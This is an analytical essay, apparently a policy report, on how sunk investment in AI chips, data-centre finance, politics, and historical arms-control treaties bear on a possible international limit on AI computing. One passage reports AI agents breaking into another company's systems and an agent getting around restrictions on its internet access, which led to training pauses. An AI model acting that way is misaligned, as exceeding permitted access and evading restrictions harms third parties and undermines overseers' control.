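Growth may not stay that high. The capacity that chip makers add each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Spending is the most likely constraint. It is approaching 1 per cent of world output, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that it already takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.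 Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, so investors wait longer to learn whether the previous project paid off.

The next table shows the effect of slower growth. Each row starts from a stock that has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, so 62 per cent of it is less than a year old.

| What happens next | Today's stock as a share of the total after 2 years | After 5 years |
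|---|---|---|
| Capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | 15% | 1% |
| Spending stays level, and each dollar buys 49% more every year | 30% | 8% |
| The capacity added each year stays level | 45% | 25% |
| Nobody adds any chips | 100% | 100% |

Retirements would change the first row very little, because chips more than five years old would be under 1 per cent of the total. Retirements matter much more in the last two rows, where old chips are a large part of the total.

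Sunk investment could still obstruct an agreement even as today's data centres become a small part of the total (first row), because an agreement signed in two years would have to deal with the chips that exist then. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, there would be nearly seven times as much of it by that point. Falling prices offset only part of this growth. Even if each dollar buys 49 per cent more capacity every year, the cost of replacing the whole stock still rises by about 75 per cent a year.

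Most of that stock would also be nearly new. With steady growth of 2.6-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is always only about a year old, even as individual chips age. A government that waits for its hardware to wear out before it accepts a limit could therefore wait for as long as the boom lasts. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running in data centres. The owners of the rest, the newest chips, had paid for them but had not begun to earn from them, so they still had the entire surplus to lose.

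A slowdown in AI investment would raise the average age of chips. If companies added the same capacity every year and retired chips after five years, the average chip would eventually be two and a half years old and have much less left to earn. Fewer owners would be waiting for new equipment to pay for itself. Companies could therefore give up the earnings an agreement puts at risk more easily after a boom than during one, unless they responded to the slowdown by lobbying harder to protect what they have.

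An agreement to stop making AI chips would lead to the outcome in the last row of the table, and it would also keep existing chips valuable for longer. Old chips lose much of their value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and under a halt there would be no newer ones. Owners would keep their chips until they broke. The five- or six-year lifespans that companies use in their accounts are therefore a poor guide to how long chips would remain valuable under a strict limit on production.

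### The same chips, better models

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the cost of developing a model falls about threefold a year. If all of that comes from better methods, 1,000 chips could do what would have taken 3,000 with the original methods after one year, and 9,000 after two. Two years of progress would then let a 1,000-chip site roughly match the 90-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier.

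The gain may be smaller. Part of any fall in cost can come from cheaper chips, which don't help someone who already owns old ones. If a threefold yearly saving included the 49 per cent yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, better methods would account for only about a twofold gain each year, and the 1,000 chips would match 4,000 after two years. Some methods may also help only in very large training runs. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a limit on hardware would probably also slow progress on methods.

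Gains in training efficiency are large enough to shape treaty proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival, and they set the limit deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. But if training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could finish such a run in a month. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and to leave room to change the limit later.

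An old cluster can thus lose commercial value while becoming able to produce more capable models. Its rent depends on how it compares with other chips. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the cluster's share of the total falls by 85 per cent in two years, and customers who want the best models will mostly go elsewhere. But its ability to train a model that helps someone break into a power grid depends on its absolute capability, which better methods increase every year.

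The two trends affect a negotiation in opposite ways. Because the chips earn less, their owners have less reason to fight a limit, and a government could afford to compensate them. But a state that worries about a rival's secret projects has to care about smaller and older clusters than before. An agreement that covered those clusters would protect more but be harder to sign. It would have to include many more owners, and inspectors would have to find chips that had been resold or put into storage.

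Old chips could also become more valuable to their owners if each one can run a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The more of this difference comes from newer chips, the faster older chips fall behind. But better software may also explain some of it, and if that software runs on older chips too, their owners have more to lose from a limit.

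### Models that nobody can recall

A trained model keeps working exactly as it did when its developer finished it, but its commercial life can be very short because rivals soon offer something better or cheaper. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones soon.

A company that has kept a model on its own servers can delete it, and inspectors might be able to confirm that particular copies are gone, though not that no others exist. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, this is no longer possible, because thousands of people may have copies on ordinary disks in countries that never signed the agreement. The developer can take down the original page and stop offering support, but it can't switch off the copies. Anyone with enough chips can keep running them, and can often train them further for a new purpose for much less money than building a model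 from scratch.

Published models are also fairly close to the best private ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months in June. For hacking and other cyber skills, it was six to seven months in October. If governments had stopped all training that month, the public would still have had models with roughly the cyber skills that the best private systems had that spring.

Publishing a model creates a different kind of lock-in from building a data centre. A published model gives its developer little future revenue to defend, since competitors can run it too, so few companies would oppose a treaty in order to protect one. But publication permanently reduces what a treaty can achieve. Suppose the limit in the worked example was worth 5 because it would keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. If someone publishes a model with that capability before the talks finish,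 the limit loses much of that value. The country might then refuse to close a data centre it would have closed a year earlier, even though the data centre has become less valuable.

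## Who would lose from a limit, and how much do they sway governments?

Data centre owners, lenders, suppliers and customers would all lose money under a limit on AI, and some of these groups have far more influence over governments than others.

### Who would bear the loss

| Group | What it could lose | Limit likely to hurt it most |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Revenue from their chips, while still paying for leases they have signed | A capacity cap below what they hold |
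| AI developers | The advantage of bigger training runs, and sales of services | A training cap for the leaders, a capacity cap for all |
| Chip makers | Future orders, and money they have invested in their customers | A limit on production |
| Lenders and insurers | Repayment of data-centre debt | A cap that idles the sites they financed |
| Utilities and host regions | Electricity sales, construction work and tax revenue | A halt to new sites |
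| Users, including armed forces | Services they rely on | A deep capacity cap, or a ban on their particular use |

The big technology companies have promised to pay far more than they owe in debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a November report by the US Federal Reserve on seven of them: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made at least $2 trillion of other promises. These were mainly contracts under which they must pay whether or not they use what they ordered, and guarantees to cover the difference if equipment resells for less than expected. Their ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed warns against comparing these figures directly. The promises include payments due many years from now,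 and the guarantees may never cost anything.

A company that must pay for its building and chips even if it abandons the site half-built has as much reason to fight a ban as the owner of a finished site. The country loses less, because it saves the labour and materials if the equipment is never made, and a payment from one American company to another stays in the country. Only payments to foreign suppliers leave it. A company may therefore fight hard against a limit that would cost its country much less than it would cost the company.

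It can be difficult to tell who would lose money on a particular site, because the answer can depend on one clause in a private contract. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes a common arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. Investors set up a separate company to build a data centre and put in some of the money, and the new company borrows the rest from private lenders. A large cloud company usually takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the debt. If a treaty then idled the chips, the cloud company would still owe rent, unless the lease let it withdraw when the law changed. If it could withdraw, the investors would lose their money first and the lenders next.

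High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt, according to Lichtenberg, while the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. Savers and pensioners therefore have money at stake in AI, often without knowing it. Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer this year, ahead of France and the United Kingdom, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* ("AI competes for capital"), citing Bloomberg data. Lenders are already nervous about some borrowers. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that in October the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached a record 3.25 per cent of the amount insured.

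If a limit cut off smaller AI firms' revenue, chip makers would lose both customers and investments. According to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed* (Schroeder, 2026), chip makers and cloud companies often invest in these firms, which spend the money on chips or computing from the same investors. The Fed thinks this arrangement could contain a downturn, because the largest firms could absorb the losses, but those firms' exposure may also be much larger than it appears in their accounts.

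Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expect to lose. On the day after the American midterm elections in November 2026, in which critics of data centres did well, the data-centre company CoreWeave fell about 9 per cent and its rival Iren about 11 per cent. Nvidia fell only 1.5 per cent, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. This would fit a fear of restrictions on American construction, since Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. A worldwide limit on chips would remove that option. However, one day of trading is weak evidence, and AI shares had already fallen sharply in October.

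### Growth, electricity and users

Politicians are most likely to care about economic growth. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information-processing technology. This probably overstates what the country would lose, because the calculation removes the investment but leaves everything else unchanged. In practice, some of the workers, electricity and borrowed money would have gone to other projects. Many of the chips also come from Taiwan, so part of the spending raises output there.

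The growth figure also measures new building, and existing data centres add little to it. Investment raises growth only when it is higher than in the previous year. A cap that held construction steady would remove the boost, and a halt would subtract from output until other spending replaced it. A government worried about growth would therefore resist a limit on expansion most strongly, and might worry less about a training cap that left construction and existing sites alone.

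Utilities have their own reason to want expansion. Chen reports that American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than 4 per cent of national consumption, and that forecasters expect 426 by 2030. A utility that builds power stations for this demand has to recover the cost, and if the data centres never open, households could end up paying. But households may also pay more if the data centres do open, because demand pushes up prices, so they could gain or lose from a limit.

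Users' dependence on AI is harder to measure. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) put the share of American firms using AI at 22 per cent, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on their operating profit, the same as a year before. Most firms could apparently manage without AI for now, but a software company that has rebuilt its work around it could not.

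Armed forces use the same commercial data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that Iran hit the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The claim may be false, since Iran is a party to the conflict, but it shows that at least one government presents such sites as military assets. A defence ministry that relies on them would oppose a limit even if the owners received full compensation.

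### A contest between asset owners

The number of groups that would lose from a limit does not alone determine who wins the political argument. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale offer a theory of how such contests develop. They focus on conflict within countries between owners of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and coal plants, which a strict policy would make worthless, and owners of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, which climate change would destroy. They think the usual explanation for weak climate agreements, free riding, in which each country wants the others to cut emissions while it does nothing, puts too little weight on this conflict.

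They assume that owners of more valuable assets have more political power. Some of this power comes from lobbying. The rest is structural, meaning that politicians avoid harming an important industry even if nobody asks them to. This creates a feedback loop in which protecting oil fields keeps their owners rich enough to defend the policy, while cutting emissions makes those owners poorer and weaker, so the next cut is easier.

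The two sides do not start out equally organised. Until the mid-1990s, according to Colgan and colleagues, fossil-fuel companies hardly fought environmentalists because the industry's importance to the economy was enough to protect it. Owners of vulnerable property often did not know they were at risk. Both sides mobilised as the damage and the threat of regulation became more visible. When each side faces the total loss of something central to it, the contest becomes what Colgan and colleagues call "existential politics", and compromise gets harder.

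Owners can also change sides. A car maker that expects to profit from electric vehicles may start to support rules it used to oppose, and a company may accept a costly rule because it would hurt competitors more. Selling an asset does not end the conflict, since the buyer has the same reason to defend it. Whether owners can convert the asset to another use matters more. Oil reserves have few other uses, so an oil state has little choice but to defend them.

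In negotiations over AI, a free rider wants its rivals to accept a limit that it hopes to escape, while an obstructor opposes any limit, even one that everyone obeys. A chip maker facing a production cap is an obstructor, because it loses sales however well its rivals comply. An AI developer facing a training cap might accept one that applied equally to its competitors, since it could then stop spending so much to keep up with them. Better verification would therefore reassure the developer but would not help the chip maker.

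### Where the theory fits AI

The theory fits the owners of AI hardware well. They are few, rich and important to the stock market, and they cannot easily escape a strict cap by using their chips for work other than AI.

The people who would benefit from a limit are harder to identify. The owner of a beach house knows what rising seas would destroy. The closest equivalents for AI include workers whose jobs it may replace, publishers whose material it copies, and banks and hospitals that AI-assisted hackers could attack. These groups want different things. A publisher could be satisfied with a licence fee, and a hospital with better security, without any limit on computing. An AI system that escaped human control could threaten almost everyone, including the owners of the data centres. Colgan and colleagues build on the argument that widely scattered interests have trouble organising. If that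 applies here, the people most worried about losing control of AI would be at a disadvantage.

Harm from AI may also come more suddenly than harm from climate change. Floods and fires get worse over decades, which gives property owners time to notice and organise. A dangerous AI system could appear after years in which nobody lost anything, so political opposition might form too late. But a serious accident short of catastrophe could mobilise people very quickly.

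The theory's feedback loop also weakens if AI hardware loses value as fast as rental prices have suggested. The owner of a chip cluster would then have to keep reinvesting to maintain political influence, whereas an oil field can support a lobby for 50 years.

Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that many owners hold assets of both kinds and that culture and institutions also shape policy. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but still fairly favourable to climate action. Both points apply strongly to AI. A bank may finance a data centre and also fear AI-assisted theft, and its position on a limit would depend on whether it worried more about losing money on the data centre or about the theft.

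### What the industry spends and what governments say

Two opposing networks of political groups spent heavily in the 2026 American elections to influence AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its backers include the AI company Anthropic. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others. For comparison, Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five biggest private oil companies spend over $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

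Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but these records are a poor measure of influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Leading the Future's side lost the Senate race in South Carolina, which was the industry groups' largest bet of the general election (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group had more success in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him.

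Technology executives also gave large sums outside these networks. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. These donors have many interests besides AI, such as taxes and rockets, so the totals overstate what they spent to prevent limits on computing.

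The Trump administration needed little persuading to support AI infrastructure. Chen describes how it has eased environmental reviews for data centres, offered them federal land, promoted exports of American AI systems and bought stakes in important suppliers. In 2025, Trump promised to use "every tool at our disposal" to build the largest AI infrastructure in the world. A limit that hurt those suppliers would also reduce the value of the government's own shares.

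China's government also wants rapid growth in AI. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030. The government has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, so it does not object to international rules as such. China has much less installed hardware to protect than the United States, but a cap at present levels would preserve the American lead. China could therefore reject such a cap mainly because it has less computing capacity, rather than to protect sunk investment.

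### The Gulf states

In May 2025 Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centres for advanced AI. Brookings discusses what they would mean "if realized", since the announced sites may not be built. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and government investment funds, which have also invested in AI projects elsewhere. For example, the Emirati fund MGX is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States.

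These deals would complicate an agreement even if only Washington and Beijing negotiated it. American companies would operate much of the hardware, so a cap that counted chips by owner would restrict sites in the Emirates, which would then have reason to demand an exemption or a separate allowance. If Washington left the Gulf sites out of the cap, China could reasonably suspect that American companies would expand there.

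Brookings warns that host states could gain lasting leverage over American decisions, because relocating large data centres would be expensive. In a dispute over an AI limit, a host could threaten to withhold electricity or permits, or to invite Chinese companies instead. But the host would need American chips and software to keep the site useful, so the United States would have leverage too. Colgan and colleagues describe how Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine climate science that threatens its oil, and it might defend a large AI industry similarly. It would have less reason to do so, because it could resell the chips but has little other use for an oil field.

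The risk of attack could make owners less attached to these sites, because an owner whose data centre may not survive the next war has less future revenue to defend. But the US government could promise to protect the sites, which would add a military commitment to the commercial one. Brookings received funding for this work from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres, although the paper is cautious about building abroad.

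### Voters and companies that wanted to slow down

The 2026 elections gave little sign that investment in data centres had won political support in the places with the most construction. Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, another state with heavy construction, after attacking his opponent as "the face of data centers". Voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

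Data centres were only one reason for these results, since voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Still, International Business Times reports that political campaigns spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres. Almost all were hostile, which suggests that candidates saw no advantage in defending data centres. Goldman Sachs warned of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. Some counties had stopped approving new sites before the election, according to Brookings.

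The theory can explain this if local people own little of what gets built. A data centre employs few people once it opens, and its profits go to shareholders elsewhere, while its neighbours worry about noise, water and electricity prices. The neighbours' interests are closer to those of people who own vulnerable assets than to those of the data centre's owners. However, most of them object to a new site nearby rather than to dangerous AI, and a company can often satisfy them by building in another state or country. Local opposition therefore reduces construction in some places without creating much support for an international cap, and it may push more construction towards the Gulf.

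Some of the companies with the most to lose have also slowed their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused further training and other work with its most capable models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

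In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. A large financial stake evidently does not stop everyone from wanting restraint. The executives' motives are harder to judge than Coxon's, because a coordinated slowdown could also save their companies money or protect their lead.

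The reported pauses stopped particular training runs and tests, but none covered construction or orders for chips, and the companies could use the hardware for other work in the meantime. Borrowing also continued, and by 4 November the five largest cloud companies had sold more than $370 billion of bonds for the year, according to The Standard. Analysts quoted by Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027. The pauses are therefore some evidence that companies would accept a limit on how they use their chips, but almost no evidence that they would give up chips or stop buying more.

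### Did the investment cause the policy?

American investment in AI has risen sharply while the US government has opposed strict limits. Investment could have caused the policy, through lobbying or officials' fear of harming the economy. The policy could also have caused the investment, since companies build more when they expect cheap land, quick permits and few restrictions. Competition with China could explain both.

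The order of events counts against the idea that existing data centres produced the policy. President Biden signed an order to lease federal land for AI sites in January 2025, and Trump welcomed the Stargate project at the White House later that month, in his first days back in office. Most of today's capacity did not yet exist. Expected investment could still have influenced both actions, because companies lobby for what they plan to build as well as for what they own. Investment may also now keep in place a policy that began for other reasons. Trump's remark about not destroying "trillions of dollars of value" fits that explanation but is not enough to establish it.

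Better evidence may come from Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Newsroom America reports that Shakeel Hashim, of the newsletter *Transformer*, predicts that Congress will pass a bill on the most advanced AI models within months, and that Trump might sign it. Researchers could then compare the votes of members of the same party whose districts have many data centres with those whose districts have few. To separate the effect of the investment from the effect of where companies choose to build, they would also need those members' votes on technology from before the data centres arrived.

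## Did weapons already built stop states from agreeing to limit them?

Governments have negotiated for a century over weapons they had already paid for. In the best-known cases, they reached agreements and destroyed expensive ships and missiles. What they had already built still affected the terms, including how much each side could keep and which weapons the agreements did not limit.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

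After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. Under a 1916 programme, the United States aimed to build a navy as strong as any other. Japan planned a front line of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain cancelled three large ships at the end of the war, hoping the Americans would slow down too. They did not, and in the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided that it would have to compete, as Maurer recounts in *Arms Control and the Washington Conference*.

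On 12 November 1921, the opening day of a conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap their unfinished capital ships and many older ones, and build no more for ten years. Most officials had assumed that any agreement would let the Americans finish the ships they had started. The US Navy's General Board had insisted on it, and Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had thought that no American administration could be expected to stop work on them.

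The final treaty kept most of this plan. The table summarises the lists in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed capital ships to scrap within 18 months | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfinished capital ships to abandon | 13 | 4, which existed mainly on paper | 6, plus 8 not yet begun |
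| Completed capital ships to keep at first | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage after a few agreed changes | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Long-term cap on tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |

The completed American ships on the scrap list were 13 to 20 years old and had little useful life left. The 13 unfinished ones had their full service lives ahead, but the government still had to pay to complete them. In the earlier formula, a large unpaid cost reduces the loss from a limit, so the United States lost much less by giving up these ships in 1922 than it would have once they were in service. Maurer notes that arms control theorists usually expect states to scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones, while these three states gave up most of their newest designs. The remaining construction costs help explain why. British Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that a naval race would hold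 back Britain's economic recovery, and President Warren Harding faced opposition at home to finishing the 1916 programme.

The caps set a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 and were within about 6 per cent of the tonnage these three navies would have after the agreed changes. The ratio therefore largely formalised their existing relative strength. This pattern fits the two smaller navies, those of France and Italy, less well. France wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's, but the others could ignore the demand because France had no major building programme under way and could not afford one. Italy received the same cap as France, 175,000 tons, even though it had come to the conference as by far the weakest of the five powers, according to Sullivan's *Italian Naval Power and the Washington Disarmament Conference*.

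Japan's planners had wanted at least 70 per cent of American naval strength. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for a promise that the United States, Britain and Japan would build no new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific (The National Interest, *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*). The American ambassador had reported from Tokyo in December 1921 that Japan's foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a wider settlement that included fortifications (Warren, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*).

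The promise left existing bases alone and exempted Hawaii. Maurer adds that neither Britain nor the United States wanted to pay for strong bases in the area anyway. The parties therefore settled a dispute over existing ships by agreeing not to build new bases. A promise about future chip factories might serve the same purpose in a deal between the United States and China.

Some scholars doubt that the treaty changed much. Bruce Berkowitz argues in *Calculated Risks* that voters would not have paid for a naval race anyway. Maurer replies that Britain had already decided to build, that Lloyd George's earlier attempts at a deal had failed, and that an agreement to build more slowly was more likely than deep cuts. Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers wanted a race, the United States would "go to it". If Berkowitz is right, the unfinished ships were worth little because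 nobody would have completed them, and the treaty is weak evidence that states will give up assets they want.

### One Japanese battleship

Hughes's plan let each of the three navies keep one very recent ship: the British *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. It listed the *Nagato*'s sister ship, the *Mutsu*, as incomplete and therefore due for scrapping. Japan insisted that the *Mutsu* was already in commission, according to a newspaper report from the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. According to Maurer, the Japanese had hurried to finish it so that the conference would have to accept it as a fact.

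By 30 November the talks had reached deadlock. The naval-history site Navy General Board describes the next two weeks using the official minutes. On 12 December Hughes told Kato and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build as well, and that the United States would complete two ships it had under construction. Balfour said Britain had nothing comparable and asked to build two of the enormous battlecruisers it had recently ordered. Hughes refused, and they settled on two new British battleships of 35,000 tons each.

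In exchange, the United States agreed to scrap two older ships and Britain four once their new ones were ready, and Japan scrapped an older battleship. Even so, because Japan kept one ship of 33,800 tons, the other two navies could add about 135,000 tons of new battleships that Hughes's original plan would have prevented.

The *Mutsu*'s future value is enough to explain why Japan fought for it, since the ship had 16-inch guns and was faster than any American battleship. But Kato also pleaded for it because of the "intense feeling" for the ship throughout Japan, according to another report in Papers Past. Japan's government may have found it hard to scrap a ship the public was proud of, whatever its military use.

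Hughes originally named the *Colorado* and the *Washington* as the two American ships to complete, but later replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia* on the grounds that the country should finish the ship on which it had spent the most. According to a report in Papers Past (1921), the *West Virginia* had cost $15 million by its launch that November and needed $10 million more to complete. Sister ships cost roughly the same in total, so the one on which the most has been spent is usually the cheapest to finish. A navy that ignored sunk costs could therefore have made the same choice, even though Hughes's reasoning resembles the sunk cost fallacy.

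### Hulls that became aircraft carriers

The treaty forbade countries to turn scrapped ships back into warships, with one exception. Each country could build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal limit of 27,000, and "in order to effect economy" it could convert them from two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. The higher limit allowed countries to use the large hulls already in their shipyards.

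The United States completed two of its unfinished battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which replaced a ship wrecked by an earthquake. Both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators could hardly have foreseen this, since the treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental.

Conversion made the treaty easier to accept because it increased what the owners could still get from permitted uses. But it also preserved large hulls for a purpose that turned out to matter more than the original one. A training cap that moved AI chips into inference would carry the same risk, because inference could later prove to be the more dangerous use.

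The three navies did scrap their ships. By December 1922, eight months before the treaty took effect, Japan had partly dismantled eleven, according to an official despatch reported in Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*. Time reported that the United States finished within the 18 months allowed. Competition then shifted to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The United States and Japan also substantially improved the old battleships they had kept. The three powers failed to agree on cruiser limits in Geneva in 1927 but reached a deal in London in 1930.

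The London agreement also ruled out new capital ships until the end of 1936, apart from a few French and Italian replacements, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Treaty, which lapsed two years later. The limits on battleships had lasted for more than a decade, even though all the parties had large fleets when they signed.

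### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on long-range nuclear missiles. It barred both sides from starting to build new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July. A protocol capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side could keep the land-based launchers it had or was already building, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept this because it had more bombers and was ahead in building missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target.

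Many American politicians disliked the unequal numbers. At Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked for equality in any future treaty, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to base the next one on equal ceilings. China would have a similar objection to a freeze on AI computing, and it may have no lead elsewhere to make up for having less computing power.

The 1972 agreement did not restrict multiple warheads. Two years earlier, each side had proposed limits that the other was bound to refuse. The American plan would have banned flight tests, which the Soviet Union still needed, and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet plan would have allowed tests but banned production and deployment, just as the United States was about to deploy. By 1975 the Americans had put missiles with three warheads each in 550 of their silos. This added 1,100 warheads without any new launchers,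 and the Soviet Union followed with bigger missiles.

Launchers were also easier to count than warheads. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the two sides relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside. Maurer describes the result as a "managed build-up", which is what most people had expected from the Washington Naval Conference in 1921. A limit on the number of data centres could fail in a similar way if owners filled the permitted buildings with better chips.

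### A missile defence that closed when it was ready

On the same day in 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. It allowed each country up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one protecting the capital and one protecting missile silos. These terms accommodated the system the Soviet Union already had around Moscow and the one the United States was building, called Safeguard, to protect silos near Grand Forks in North Dakota. In 1974 they reduced the allowance to one site each, and each country kept the one it had.

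The US Army declared the Grand Forks site fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut most of it down within months. The Safeguard programme had cost roughly $6 billion.

Congress closed the site although no treaty required it to, whereas a government acting on the sunk cost fallacy would have tried to keep it. The site probably seemed to be little loss, since its hundred interceptors could not stop a Soviet force with multiple warheads and it was expensive to run. It is harder to explain why the government kept paying for construction for more than three years after signing a treaty that removed most of Safeguard's purpose. It may have wanted operating experience or something to trade in later talks. It may also have wanted to finish what it had started, a tendency that Boehne and Paese examined.

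### Destroying weapons in service

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of weapons they had already deployed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Some were nearly new, since the first American Pershing II missiles had reached Europe only in 1983. By the deadline in mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Because the limit was zero for both sides, the negotiators did not have to agree on a ratio, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

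These numbers overstate what the owners gave up. The treaty did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile. The treaty was also harder to verify because the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by their neutron emissions (Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

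States with chemical weapons were willing to give them up but struggled to destroy them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension of five. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The work was late because destroying chemical agents safely is slow and expensive and because people living near several American depots objected to incinerators, and past spending on the weapons had little to do with it.

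Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in the 1980s, before the convention existed, so joining the convention required less sacrifice than it might seem. Lamberth and Scharre think that states banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because chemical weapons are much less useful. The total covers only the weapons that governments declared, and international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

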